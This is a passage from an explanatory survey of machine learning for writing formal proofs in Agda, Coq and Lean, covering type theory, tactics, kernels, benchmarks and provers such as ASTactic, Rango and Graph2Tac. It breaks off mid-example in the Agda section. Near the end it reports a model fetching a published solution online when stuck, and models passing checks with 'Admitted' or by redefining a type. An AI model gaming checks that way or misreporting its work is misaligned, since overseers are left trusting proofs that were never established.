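# Machine learning for writing proofs in Agda, Coq and Lean

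## What a proof assistant checks and what a model has to write

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking mechanically that each proof establishes its statement. Agda, Coq and Lean are three of the best known. (Coq's developers renamed it Rocq in 2025, but most research papers use the old name.) Mathematicians use proof assistants to check long arguments, and programmers use them to prove that software does what it should. All three systems are based on dependent type theory, a logic in which statements and proofs are both expressions in a single programming language.

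Researchers apply machine learning to formal proofs because writing them by hand is slow. The Logic Theorist, a program from 1956, found proofs for 38 of 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, and early researchers hoped that computers would soon discover new mathematics alone. According to *Consult the Scholar* (Averill, 2026), that hope faded because the number of possible steps explodes as proofs get longer, and by the 1970s it was clear that software verification needed human guidance. With a proof assistant, a person finds the argument and the machine checks it. The results include a formal proof of the four colour theorem and CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly. But *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (Li, Sun et al., 2024) notes that such projects took several PhD-years. An obvious way to reduce this work is to have a model write the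 formal proof while the proof assistant still checks it.

### Statements as types

A type in a programming language describes what kind of thing a value is. The number 3 has type `Nat`, the type of natural numbers, and a function that doubles a number has type `Nat → Nat`. A type checker checks that the types in a program match, without running it. Type theory treats a statement p as a type whose values are the proofs of p. Proving p therefore means writing a program of type p, which the type checker can then check.

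Implication is the easiest case. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, so its type is `p → q`, with the same arrow as in `Nat → Nat`. Take the statement `p → q → p`, "if p, then if q, then p". Its proof in Lean is

```
fun hp => fun hq => hp
```

which receives a proof `hp` of p and a proof `hq` of q and returns `hp`. With data in place of proofs, the same text is the program that takes two inputs and gives back the one it received first. Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, draws this comparison and adds that Lean's checker treats a theorem and any other definition alike. The remaining connectives go the same way: a proof of "p and q" is a pair of proofs, and a proof of "not p" is a function from p to `False`, a type with no values. Logicians call the correspondence Curry–Howard. Automath, a system of the 1960s, was by Averill's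 account arguably the first interactive prover and the first proof system to use it.

Dependent types are types that can mention values, such as numbers. The usual example is "lists of length n", which is a different type for each n. Equations are also types of this kind. `3 + 0 = 3` is one type, `4 + 0 = 4` is another, and "for every n, n + 0 = n" is the type of functions that take a number n and return a proof of the equation for that n. PLFA's *Induction*, a chapter of an online Agda textbook, reads "for all" in this way and treats ordinary functions as the special case in which the result type does not depend on the input. A type can also bundle data with proofs. Lean's textbook defines a semigroup as a type, a multiplication on it and a proof that the multiplication is associative, so constructing a semigroup requires supplying that proof.

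This expressiveness sometimes requires programmers to write extra proofs. For example, a program that joins a list of length n to an empty list returns a list of length n + 0. Lean's type checker simplifies n + 0 to n automatically, so it accepts the result where a list of length n is expected. In Coq and Agda, with the usual definition of addition, the programmer has to prove that the two lengths are equal.

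### One equation in three systems

The difference comes from how each library defines addition. All three build the natural numbers from zero and a successor operation (`succ` in Lean, `S` in Coq, `suc` in Agda), so that 2 is the successor of the successor of zero. Lean then defines addition by recursion on the second argument:

```
m + 0       =  m
m + succ n  =  succ (m + n)
```

Coq and Agda recurse on the first:

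```
0 + m       =  m
S n + m     =  S (n + m)
```

These define the same function, and the choice between them doesn't matter in a proof on paper. It does matter in a proof assistant, because the type checker simplifies expressions by unfolding definitions, and it can unfold an addition only if the argument under recursion reduces to zero or a successor. Lean's addition recurses on the second argument, so `n + 0` simplifies to `n`. The proof of `n + 0 = n` is therefore a single word, `rfl` (short for reflexivity), which works when both sides compute to the same thing.

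```
theorem right_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

That word does not prove `0 + n = n`. The second argument is now the variable `n`, which could be zero or a successor, so the computation gets stuck. The proof needs induction, which means showing that the equation holds for `0` and that if it holds for some `k`, it holds for `k + 1`.

```
theorem left_zero (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
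  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    show (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1
    rw [ih]
```

The word `by` opens a list of tactics, commands that each change what remains to be proved. What remains, together with the hypotheses available, is the proof state. Lean displays it after every step, with the goal behind the sign `⊢`:

```
at the start             n : Nat
                         ⊢ 0 + n = n

after induction,         ⊢ 0 + 0 = 0
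case zero

after induction,         k : Nat
case succ                ih : 0 + k = k
                         ⊢ 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1

after show               k : Nat
                         ih : 0 + k = k
                         ⊢ 0 + k + 1 = k + 1

after rw [ih]            no goals
```

The zero case contains no variable, so `rfl` closes it. In the successor case, `show` restates the goal with the successor on the outside, a form that is equal by Lean's definition of addition. Then `rw [ih]` uses the induction hypothesis to replace `0 + k` with `k`. Both sides are now `k + 1`, and `rw` closes such goals automatically.

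In Coq the two equations trade places. The proof of `0 + n = n` is pure computation, as *Induction*, a set of lecture notes on verifying systems, shows with two tactics, `simpl` (simplify) and `reflexivity`. On `n + 0 = n`, `simpl` has no effect. Software Foundations' *Induction*, from a standard Coq textbook, also tries splitting into cases without induction. The case n = 0 goes through, but the case where n is the successor of some k leads to the same obstacle with k in place of n, and one could go on splitting forever. Induction supplies the missing hypothesis about k:

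```
Theorem right_zero : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof.
  induction n as [| k IH].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IH. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

Here is the successor case, step by step (Coq prints a double line where Lean prints `⊢`):

```
after induction          IH : k + 0 = k
                         ⊢ S k + 0 = S k

after simpl              IH : k + 0 = k
                         ⊢ S (k + 0) = S k

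after rewrite IH         IH : k + 0 = k
                         ⊢ S k = S k

after reflexivity        no goals
```

Agda has the same definition as Coq and hence the same asymmetry, but the user works differently. The course notes in the University of Waterloo's *Induction* begin with a function whose body is a hole, written `{!!}`, and ask Agda to split the hole into cases. Agda rewrites the program text and reports the type that each new hole must have:

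```
right-zero : ∀ (n : ℕ) → n + zero ≡ n
right-zero zero    = {!!}      -- goal: zero ≡ zero
right-zero (suc k) = {!!}      -- goal: suc (k + zero) ≡ suc k
```

The user fills `refl` into the hole for zero. For the successor, the function calls itself on `k`, which yields a proof of `k + zero ≡ k`, and `cong suc` applies `suc` to both sides of that equation:

```
right-zero zero    = refl
right-zero (suc k) = cong suc (right-zero k)
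```

The induction is written as recursion, and the recursive call is allowed because `k` is smaller than `suc k`. Agda also checks that recursive functions terminate, because a line like `right-zero n = right-zero n` has the right type but proves nothing.

The example can mislead a model that learns from several systems. The statements look nearly identical across the three languages, but the one-word proof of `0 + n = n` that works in Coq and Agda produces an error in Lean. Whether the proof works depends on how addition is defined, which the statement does not show.

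The difference between scripts and holes also matters for training data. Most proofs in Coq and Lean are tactic scripts, which omit the proof states they pass through. According to *Software Foundations*, a reader used to Coq can replay a short script mentally, but this becomes next to impossible with anything much longer. Training a model on pairs of proof state and tactic therefore requires running the scripts through the proof assistant and recording the states. An Agda proof is a program whose text shows the structure of the argument, although the Waterloo notes warn that Agda's `rewrite` keyword hides the goal before and after it.

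### From the script to the kernel

A finished script is still some distance from the object that Lean or Coq checks. That object is the proof term, a complete program whose type is the theorem. UW PLSE's *Proof Terms in Rocq* (2025), from the programming languages group at the University of Washington, proves that X and Y together imply X, either with the script `intros. apply H.` or with the single automatic tactic `auto`. The underlying proof term looks like this:

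```
fun (X Y : Prop) (H : X) (_ : Y) => H
```

Apart from the type annotations, it is the function from the beginning of this account, which takes two proofs and returns one of them. Tactics are programs that write such terms piece by piece. For `left_zero` in Lean, a proof term without its annotations could be

```
fun n => Nat.rec rfl (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih) n
```

where `Nat.rec` is the recursor, the basic rule that Lean generates along with the natural numbers. Given a family of types M(0), M(1), M(2) and so on, a value of M(0), and a function that turns a value of M(k) into a value of M(k + 1), the recursor yields a value of M(n) for every n. If every M(n) is the type of numbers, this rule defines functions such as addition. If M(n) is the statement 0 + n = n, the same rule is mathematical induction.

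The elaborator turns the user's text into a proof term by filling in what the user leaves out. It works out missing types and arguments, looks up which addition a `+` refers to, and runs the tactics. Even the numeral `1` becomes `@OfNat.ofNat.{0} Nat (nat_lit 1) (instOfNatNat (nat_lit 1))` in Lean's internal version. According to Lean's reference manual, the elaborator also translates pattern matching and recursive definitions into recursors, because the core logic has neither. That translation also serves as a proof that the function terminates.

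The kernel receives the result. It is little more than a type checker for the core logic, and it does not search for proofs or fill in missing parts. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) puts Lean's kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++; everything else in Lean generates terms for the kernel to check. Other programmers have written independent kernels, in Rust and in Lean itself, that can recheck proof terms exported from Lean. Coq also has a kernel of this kind. Agda has no separate small kernel and relies on its whole type checker.

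Lean's kernel also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. A 400-line proof establishes a theorem as well as a four-line one. A model can therefore prove a theorem without reproducing the human proof, so comparing the two word by word is a poor way to grade the model's output.

### Why a wrong guess is normally harmless

As Lean's manual notes, each tactic has to produce a term that the kernel checks, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. Neither can a mistake by a language model that picks the tactics. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, one can use an arbitrarily complicated program to find a proof without having to trust any code beyond the kernel, provided one exports the proof and checks it separately. Without the export, one is also trusting the elaborator and the parser.

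In practice a wrong guess does one of a few things. Often the tactic just fails with an error and the proof state stays as it was. Sometimes it succeeds and makes matters worse. Lean's *Interlude* on tactics has a good example, a version of `left_zero` with the sides of the equation swapped and addition written as a function `plusR`. At one point the goal is

```
n + 1 = plusR 0 n + 1
```

and the induction hypothesis says `n = plusR 0 n`. Rewriting with the hypothesis from left to right turns the goal into

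```
plusR 0 n + 1 = plusR 0 (plusR 0 n) + 1
```

which is true, legal and more complicated than before. Rewriting from right to left finishes the proof. There are also tactics that can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. Faced with "p or q", a prover may commit to proving p when only q holds. The Coq lecture notes call such tactics unsafe, but the danger is only that of a dead end. The prover has to back up, some computing time is gone, and no false theorem has entered the library.

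A file can compile without proving what its author intended. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for any missing proof and is useful when drafting. In Lean's textbook, a proof that addition is commutative needs the fact `succ (n + m) = succ n + m`. The textbook puts `sorry` at that spot, then replaces it with a separate proof of the fact. A file with `sorry` in it compiles with a warning, not an error, so a training program that counts every file without errors as a success would reward incomplete proofs. Coq's counterpart is `Admitted`. An axiom is more dangerous, since it declares that a statement has a proof without giving one. The textbook's example declares an axiom of type `False` and then derives 1 = 0 in one line, which the kernel accepts. Any serious check of a machine-written proof has to look for both placeholders and axioms. Two further risks are errors in the kernel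 itself and a formal statement that does not express what its author meant.

### What there is to learn

Researchers have cut the work of proving into tasks that a model can learn separately. Li and colleagues organize their survey of more than 180 papers around them. With whole proofs as an entry of their own, and with the addition example for illustration, the tasks look like this:

| Task | Input | Output | Example |
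|---|---|---|---|
| Premise selection | a goal and a library of proved results | the few results likely to help | for `n + m = m + n` in Coq: `n + 0 = n` and `n + S m = S (n + m)` |
| Next tactic | a proof state | one tactic | for `S (k + 0) = S k`, given `IH`: `rewrite IH` |
| Whole proof | a formal statement | a complete script or program | the full text of `right_zero` |
| Statement translation (autoformalization) | ordinary mathematical prose | a formal statement | "adding zero on the left changes nothing" becomes `∀ n, 0 + n = n` |

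Premise selection is trivial when there are only two lemmas, but it becomes harder as the library grows. Early systems treated it as classification, using a neural network to predict whether a candidate lemma is relevant to a given theorem. Later ones turn goals and lemmas into vectors and retrieve the lemmas closest to the goal. Sometimes the library doesn't contain the needed result. In the Coq notes, for example, the proof that addition is commutative gets stuck at `S (n1 + n2) = n2 + S n1`, and continuing requires stating and proving a new lemma.

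A model that predicts the next tactic needs a search procedure around it, because its top suggestion will often be wrong. The procedure gets several tactics from the model, runs each one, and decides which of the resulting proof states to pursue. A system that writes whole proofs submits a finished text to the checker without this search, but it has to choose every tactic after the first without seeing the proof state in which it will run. Autoformalization, the translation of informal mathematics into formal language, is described by Li and colleagues as notoriously challenging. The proof assistant can confirm that a translated statement is well formed, but not that it matches the meaning of the original prose. When a proof is translated, the checker can also test whether the formal version is valid.

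Most current systems perform all of these tasks with language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text that includes textbooks, program code and some formal proofs. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, stress that this teaches a model to imitate the patterns of written reasoning but gives it no explicit mechanism for tracking a proof state.

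Training on examples, or supervised fine-tuning, continues with pairs of input and desired output, for instance a theorem and a correct Lean proof of it. For an input x and a target with tokens y₁, …, y_T, the training adjusts the network to make the following quantity small:

```
−  Σ (t = 1 to T)  log p( y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1) )
```

The sum is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the correct proof, given the tokens before it. This method has the weakness that Averill describes for imitation in general. At test time the model reaches proof states that never occurred in training, and its errors compound. Published proofs make this worse because their authors have deleted the dead ends. Training only on finished scripts therefore gives the model few examples of goals like the one left by the botched rewrite above, and little chance to learn how to get out of them.

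In reinforcement learning, the model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. As Asperti and colleagues describe it, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and a reward comes at the end. Training then makes the sequences that received higher rewards more probable. Most uses of language models need human judges, or a second model that imitates them, to provide the reward, but for formal proofs the proof assistant provides it. This reward is easy to obtain and almost impossible to game, but it is sparse. A long proof with one bad step near the end gets the same zero as nonsense, and the model learns nothing from a theorem it never proves.

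### Counting successes

Since a language model picks its tokens partly at random, two attempts at one theorem usually differ, and trying again is a sensible strategy. Researchers report the results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy figure. The usual remedy is to run a larger number n, count the c successes, and calculate how often a random choice of k attempts out of the n would contain at least one success:

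```
pass@k  =  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a set of a things. The denominator counts all choices of k attempts, and the numerator counts those made up entirely of failures. If there are fewer than k failures, the numerator is zero and the estimate is 1. A benchmark's score is the average estimate over its problems.

If a model makes ten attempts at a theorem and two succeed, there are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the attempts. Of these, C(8, 3) = 56 contain only failures, so the pass@3 estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Treating each attempt as having a 20% chance of success gives 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and this method's estimates are too low on average. The same ten attempts give a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of about 78%, so a prover's score means very little unless k is reported with it.

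A high pass@k can mean little in ordinary question answering, because somebody still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. In formal proving, the checker does this. If a model writes a thousand attempts and the checker accepts one, the theorem is proved, and the other 999 have only used computing time.

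## CoqGym and its successors: learning tactics from human proofs

Most attempts to teach a machine to write Coq proofs start from human-written proofs. The first large experiment of this kind, reported in *Machine Learning of Coq Proof Guidance* (Kaliszyk, Mamane and Urban, 2014), covered only premise selection and did not produce any proofs. It used CoRN, a library of constructive mathematics from Nijmegen with 5,021 proofs, including one of the fundamental theorem of algebra.

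To find out what each proof used, they relied on code that Mamane had added to Coq. Whenever Coq stores a new theorem, this code goes through the statement and the proof term and records every named object in them. The proof term is a better source than the script, because a tactic like `auto` can use a lemma that the script never mentions. But the raw list is too long, because Coq treats theorems and definitions alike. Every proof about natural numbers appears to depend on `nat` and `S`, which are too obvious to be worth recommending. They used a crude rule to separate the names. A name that appears in any statement in the library counts as a feature, used to describe what theorems are about, while one that appears only in proof terms counts as a dependency to predict. An average theorem in CoRN has about 10 features and 11 dependencies.

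They compared three methods and a combination. The k-nearest-neighbours method (k-NN) finds the proved theorems with features most like those of the new theorem and recommends the results used in their proofs. Naive Bayes estimates, for each earlier result, the probability that a theorem with these features needs it. The third method, MePo, doesn't use past proofs. It picks results that share symbols with the statement, then results that share symbols with those. For each theorem, the learners could train only on what came before it in the library.

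On average, the first 100 suggestions contained 72.6% of the dependencies for naive Bayes, 72.3% for k-NN, 74.9% for the combined ranking and only 17.0% for MePo, so past proofs were a far better guide than shared symbols. Even the better methods missed about a quarter of the dependencies, and one missing lemma can block a proof. Covering every dependency took about 430 suggestions on average, even though the researchers stopped counting at 1,024. The methods only suggested lemmas, so a person or another program still had to write the proof.

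### Recording 71,000 proofs

*Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (Yang and Deng, 2019) focuses on tactics and introduces CoqGym, a dataset of 70,856 human-written proofs. Earlier datasets of tactic proofs held a few thousand theorems at most. The proofs in CoqGym come from 123 projects, on subjects from pure mathematics to hardware and compilers.

To build CoqGym, Yang and Deng ran every proof script and saved the proof state before each tactic. Coq had no interface for exporting its internal data, so they modified it, leaving the proof checker unchanged. They stored all expressions in the kernel's form, without notation, so that a model would not have to work out which addition a `+` stands for. They also saved everything that a proof could refer to at each step, which averaged 10,350 definitions and earlier results, plus 5.6 local hypotheses.

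Coq keeps a list of open goals but does not record which goal came from which. Yang and Deng recovered these links by comparing the lists before and after each tactic. If the list changes from [2, 7] to [8, 9, 7], the tactic must have replaced goal 2 with goals 8 and 9. Repeating this for a whole script gives a tree with the theorem at the root and a tactic on every branch. The method fails when one tactic acts on several goals at once, but they lost less than 1% of the data this way.

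### ASTactic and CoqHammer

Previous systems chose each tactic from a fixed list. That is a serious limit, because 53% of the tactics in CoqGym take at least one argument, and the argument is often a hypothesis that exists only in that proof. Yang and Deng's model, ASTactic, instead builds the tactic as a syntax tree, following a grammar for a simplified version of Coq's tactic language. For `rewrite IH`, the step that used the induction hypothesis in the proof of `n + 0 = n`, it would go through these stages (with the grammar's names simplified):

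```
tactic
rewrite  terms  location
rewrite  term   location
rewrite  NAME   location
rewrite  IH     location
rewrite  IH
```

At each step the model expands one unfinished part of the tactic. It first chooses the rule for `rewrite` over the rules for `apply`, `induction` and other tactics. It then selects the options for rewriting with one term, from left to right. Where the grammar calls for a name, it scores the hypotheses and lemmas in its input and picks one, so it can't name a lemma that doesn't exist. If the location is empty, the rewrite applies to the goal.

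The model uses two neural networks. The first turns the goal and each available hypothesis or lemma into a vector of 256 numbers by combining the parts of the expression from the bottom up. The second builds the tactic tree from these vectors. Yang and Deng trained the networks together on 190,000 human proof steps to make the human's choice more probable at every node. As rough simplifications, they left user-defined tactics and any argument more complicated than a name or a small number out of the grammar, and they gave the model all the local hypotheses but at most ten of the thousands of results in the wider environment.

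To prove a theorem, the system takes the 20 most probable tactics, follows one as far as it leads and backs up when it gets stuck. With up to 300 tactics and ten minutes per theorem, ASTactic proved 12.2% of the 13,137 test theorems, while `easy`, the best of Coq's simple automatic tactics, proved 4.9%. Most of the proofs ASTactic found were short, averaging 6.0 steps against 12.5 for the human proofs in the test set. Sometimes its proof was also better than the human one. For (r1 − r2) · r3 = r1 · r3 − r2 · r3, the human script unfolds the definition of subtraction and applies two lemmas, while ASTactic's proof is `intros. ring.`, where `ring` is a procedure for this sort of algebra.

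CoqHammer, an older tool, did twice as well. Kaliszyk had built it with Łukasz Czajka, and it supplies the part that the CoRN experiment lacked. It translates the goal and a selection of lemmas into first-order logic, a simpler language without dependent types, and passes them to external automatic provers such as Vampire and Z3. If one of them finds a proof, CoqHammer uses that proof's lemmas as hints to search for a new proof inside Coq. The kernel checks only this second proof. CoqHammer proved 17.8% of the test theorems with a limit of 20 seconds for the external provers, and 24.8% with ten minutes.

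ASTactic and CoqHammer together proved 30.0%. Because CoqHammer either closes a goal or leaves it unchanged, the system tried it first at each step and, if it failed, used a tactic from ASTactic to break the goal into smaller ones. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) describes a system that still divides the work this way, with a language model, GPT-5.2, splitting the goals and CoqHammer closing what it can.

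### Why splitting by project is harder

Yang and Deng put each project entirely into the training data or entirely into the test data. Shuffling all the theorems and holding some back would give a much easier test, because closely related theorems could end up in both sets. For example, CompCert, the verified C compiler, has a lemma `val_inject_compose` about program values and a nearly identical one, `memval_inject_compose`, about the contents of memory. Their proofs begin alike, and the second can use the first. A random split could easily put one in the training data and the other in the test data. It could also train a model on theorems that come later in the library and build on the one it has to prove. Splitting by project tests the model on definitions, lemmas and proof habits that are new to it, as they would be if someone used it on a new development.

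*Rango* (Thompson, Saavedra et al., 2024) measured the difference by training the same prover twice, once with a split by project and once with a split by file, in which other files from a test project could appear in the training data. Both versions were tested on 500 theorems that neither had seen. When the prover could not look anything up in the project, it solved 17.8% of them after the split by project and 25.4% after the split by file. A split by theorem should be easier still, because it leaves a theorem's neighbours from the same file in the training data.

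However, splitting by project makes the score depend heavily on which projects end up in the test set. Across the twelve that Thompson and colleagues used, their full prover's success rate ranged from 13.2% to 83.4%. Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues (2024) point out in *Graph2Tac* that researchers working with other proof assistants have often split by theorem, so their percentages are not comparable with those for Coq.

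### Learning from the project at hand

A user halfway through a project has already written definitions and proofs, and a prover may legitimately use them. ASTactic could cite a lemma from the current project but did not learn from the project's proofs. Most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from enabling provers to learn from those proofs.

Proverbot9001 still learned only in advance, but it showed that learned provers could handle a large, practical project. Sanchez-Stern, Saul and colleagues tested it on CompCert in *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (2019). It proved 28% of the test theorems with the help of other solvers, and even without that help it completed four times as many proofs as earlier learned models.

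Tactician, a plug-in for Coq, also uses k-NN, this time to choose tactics. It keeps a database of proof states and the tactics that people used in them. For a new goal, it searches the 1,000 most recent steps for the states with the most similar features and tries the same tactics. It needs no training, and a proof that the user finished a minute ago is already in the database. Blaauwbroek and colleagues compared this with a version that searched a fixed collection of older proofs. The fixed version proved 15.0% of their test theorems, and the version that included the user's recent proofs proved 25.8%. Tactician copies tactics exactly, including their arguments, so it can't suggest `rewrite` with a lemma that nobody has rewritten with before.

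Graph2Tac, a neural network that runs inside Tactician, can. Like most such networks, it represents each definition as a vector that it learns in training, which means that a definition from a new project has no vector. Blaauwbroek and colleagues therefore trained a second part of the network to calculate a vector from the text of the definition. The input is a graph in which, for instance, the definition `f x = x + x` has a node for each function application and links to the nodes for `+` and for the natural numbers. In training, every definition has both a learned vector and a calculated one, and the network adjusts to make this quantity small:

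```
1  −  (calculated vector · learned vector)
```

Both vectors have length 1, so the quantity is zero exactly when they are the same. In a new project, Graph2Tac calculates the vector for each definition after the vectors for the definitions it depends on. If a user defines `double` and then defines `quadruple` in terms of it, the vector for `double` is ready when the network calculates the one for `quadruple`.

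Graph2Tac proved 17.4% of the test theorems with random vectors for new definitions and 26.1% with calculated ones. The higher figure is hardly better than that of Tactician's lookup method, which is far simpler and needs no training, but the two methods often solve different theorems. Together they proved 33.2% while sharing one processor and a ten-minute limit. Blaauwbroek and colleagues left one package out of the results because Graph2Tac's proofs there relied on an inconsistency, which made them worthless.

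Rango, the prover of Thompson and colleagues, gives the user's earlier proofs to a language model as reading material. The model is a version of DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters, small even for 2024, which they fine-tuned to write the next tactic. Before each step, Rango compares the current proof state s with every state in every earlier proof in the same file or in the files it imports. The relevance of a proof P is that of its best match:

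```
relevance(P)  =  max over the states s_i in P of  similarity(s, s_i)
```

Rango measures similarity with BM25, a text-search formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Here the words are the names in the proof state. Rango adds the best-matching proofs and the statements of relevant lemmas to the model's input, and repeats the search after every tactic. If a tactic produces an error, Rango starts the proof again from the beginning.

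On `memval_inject_compose`, the search first turned up the proof of the similar lemma about values, which begins with `intros. inv H`. Later it found a proof that ends by applying a lemma about values to the contents of memory. Rango's own proof follows both:

```
intros. inv H; inv H0; econstructor. auto.
eapply val_inject_compose; eauto.
```

Thompson and colleagues then removed parts of the system and retrained it. On 500 theorems, the full version proved 30.0%, compared with 29.0% without the lemmas and 20.4% without the earlier proofs. The earlier proofs therefore helped much more than the lemmas, although the CoRN experiment and much later work had concentrated on selecting lemmas. When a neural network judged the similarity of proof states, the success rate on the full benchmark fell from 32.0% to 22.0%. Giving the model the lines just above the theorem worked almost as well as the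 whole retrieval system, with 31.3%, which suggests that much of what a prover needs is nearby in the same file.

### Which scores are comparable

Thompson and colleagues built a larger dataset, CoqStoq, to train and test Rango. It has 196,929 theorems from 2,226 GitHub projects. Its benchmark has 10,396 theorems from twelve projects that they did not use for fine-tuning, and 6,091 of those theorems come from CompCert.

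| Test | Theorems | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| CoqGym test projects (Yang and Deng) | 13,137 | ASTactic 12.2%, CoqHammer 24.8%, both 30.0% |
| CompCert (Sanchez-Stern and colleagues) | test set from one project | Proverbot9001 with other solvers 28% |
| Packages outside the training data (Blaauwbroek and colleagues) | 2,000, before exclusions | Tactician 25.8%, Graph2Tac 26.1%, both 33.2% |
| CoqStoq benchmark (Thompson and colleagues) | 10,396 | Rango 32.0%, Tactician 24.8%, Proverbot9001 19.3% |
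| Two newer projects (Thompson and colleagues) | 1,171 | Rango 30.1%, Tactician 28.3%, Proverbot9001 18.5% |
| Three projects (Thompson and colleagues) | 496 | Rango 55.6%, Graph2Tac 53.4% |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, and even those didn't always come from identical conditions. ASTactic with CoqHammer and Rango were tested on different theorems, so the table doesn't show that they are nearly equally good. On the CoqStoq benchmark, Rango had a graphics card, while Tactician and Proverbot9001 ran on ordinary processors, which are all they can use. In the last row, Graph2Tac was tested on older versions of the projects because it needed an older version of Coq, so a lead of eleven theorems doesn't settle which prover is better.

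A more serious problem is that Rango's model, DeepSeek-Coder, was pretrained on public code. The CoqStoq projects are public, so that code may have included the human proofs of Rango's test theorems. Thompson and colleagues therefore added two projects that started after the model's training data ended, shown in their own row of the table. There, Rango proved 6% more theorems than Tactician, down from 29% more. Tactician, which has no pretraining, did better on the new projects than on the old ones, while Rango did slightly worse. Leaked proofs would produce this pattern, but two projects are too few to tell whether leaked proofs or ordinary differences between projects caused it.

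### General-purpose models on Coq

By early 2026, a general-purpose model could write Coq proofs without any of this machinery. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, February 2026) reports experiments that Stérin ran with Yannick Forster using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The largest concerned the busy beaver number BB(4), the greatest number of steps that a Turing machine with four states and two symbols can take from a blank tape before it halts. An existing Coq development proves the value of BB(4) through 260 lemmas. Given this development with the proofs removed, Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the lemmas with no human help after the first prompt.

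The model worked as an agent on a machine with Coq installed, where it could write files, run the compiler and read the errors. It had no lemma retrieval or special tools. Stérin had to block its web access because in earlier runs it had gone online when it got stuck on the last two lemmas, and the human solution is published there. The run used about 105 million tokens and cost roughly $234. Claude worked out these figures from the transcript, and Stérin was not sure they were right.

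In the discussion of the post, Snir Broshi asked whether the model had already learned the published solution in training. Stérin agreed that it most likely had. He had disguised and shuffled the development as a precaution, but the model still identified the problem. He pointed out that only four of the 258 proofs, all trivial, were identical to the originals, and that the new proofs were 20% shorter on average. Broshi then looked at five of the shorter ones and found that the model had mostly joined lines with semicolons. Stérin expected most of the proofs to use the original argument in a more compact form. The count of 258 is therefore weak evidence that the model can find new proofs, because a model that has partly memorized an argument can easily produce a different text.

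The smaller experiments are better evidence because, according to Stérin, their solutions had never been online. Opus 4.6 completed an 18-page assignment from a university Coq course and finished a proof about intuitionistic arithmetic, including a tedious lemma that the people who set the problem had given up on. In both cases, as with BB(4), people had already chosen the definitions and broken the work into lemmas. Stérin concluded that researchers can now design the structure of a formal proof and leave the details to a model.

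In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.6 the twelve problems from the December 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The model's training data ended in May 2025, so the solutions could not have leaked into it. Opus 4.6 proved ten of the problems in Coq, at an estimated cost of $1,760. One of the ten proofs was worthless at first, because the formal statement of a problem about a two-player game accidentally allowed a strategy of never moving, which made the theorem trivial. With a corrected statement, the model found a real proof in about an hour.

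Before this, Baudart and colleagues had tried the model on 244 older competition problems with only the compiler, and it proved 198, or 81%. The 46 failures included 20 files that compiled without errors but did not prove the theorem. In 14 of these the model had used `Admitted`, and in the other six it had redefined a type, which changed the theorem's meaning. The group's checking tool now isolates the model's proof and tests whether it proves the original statement.

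Better tools have since raised the scores further. Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, had one model design tools for others and kept the ones that improved results. On the same 244 problems, with a limit of five minutes each, GPT-5.6 Terra proved 54% with just the compiler and 88% with the new tools, which let it try single tactics and see the resulting proof state. Under the same limit and with only the compiler, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 43%, about half of what the older Opus 4.6 had achieved, so the time allowed probably matters more here than the model. A tool for searching the library did not change the number of problems solved, although the models used it constantly. However, competition problems need few library lemmas, so this result may not carry over to a project like CompCert.

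CoqStoq is still a common source of test theorems from real projects in 2026, but test conditions vary too much for the scores to be directly comparable. *RAIN* (2026) allows an agent 30 minutes on each of 100 random theorems from the benchmark. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) also uses 100 CoqStoq theorems but gives each model one attempt, without retrieval or any feedback from Coq. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) gives an agent up to 30 tries to reprove each of 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a Coq framework for reasoning about programs. The agent has no access to the network or the version history, where it could find the deleted proofs. These precautions stop it from looking up the answer, but they can't remove what the model learned in pretraining. Splitting the data by project has the same problem, since the pretraining data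 of a model trained on most of GitHub includes both the training and the test projects. Thompson and colleagues' check on newer projects still works, but each new model needs a new set of projects.

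## The Agda dataset: learning from the structure of types

CoqGym's method of recording the proof state before each tactic does not carry over to Agda, which has no separate tactic language. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) explains that users can write tactics in Agda itself, with a feature that lets a program take apart and build Agda expressions. However, tactics play only a small part in Agda development.

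There is also little Agda code to learn from. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports 3,049 GitHub repositories for Agda and more than 24 million for Python. In *Learning Structure-Aware Representations of Dependent Types*, Kogkalidis, Melkonian and Bernardy (2024) attribute the focus on Coq and Lean to historical momentum, because researchers built on the datasets that already existed for those languages and Agda had none. Their paper provides the first Agda dataset and a small neural network, Quill, that uses it for premise selection.

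### A hole at every point of a proof

An Agda user often writes a proof by leaving holes and filling them one by one. Kogkalidis and colleagues reverse this process. Their tool, agda2train, takes a finished file that Agda has already checked, removes a piece of a proof, and records what Agda knows about the resulting hole. It does this for every sub-expression of every proof in the file. Take one line from a proof that addition is commutative:

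```
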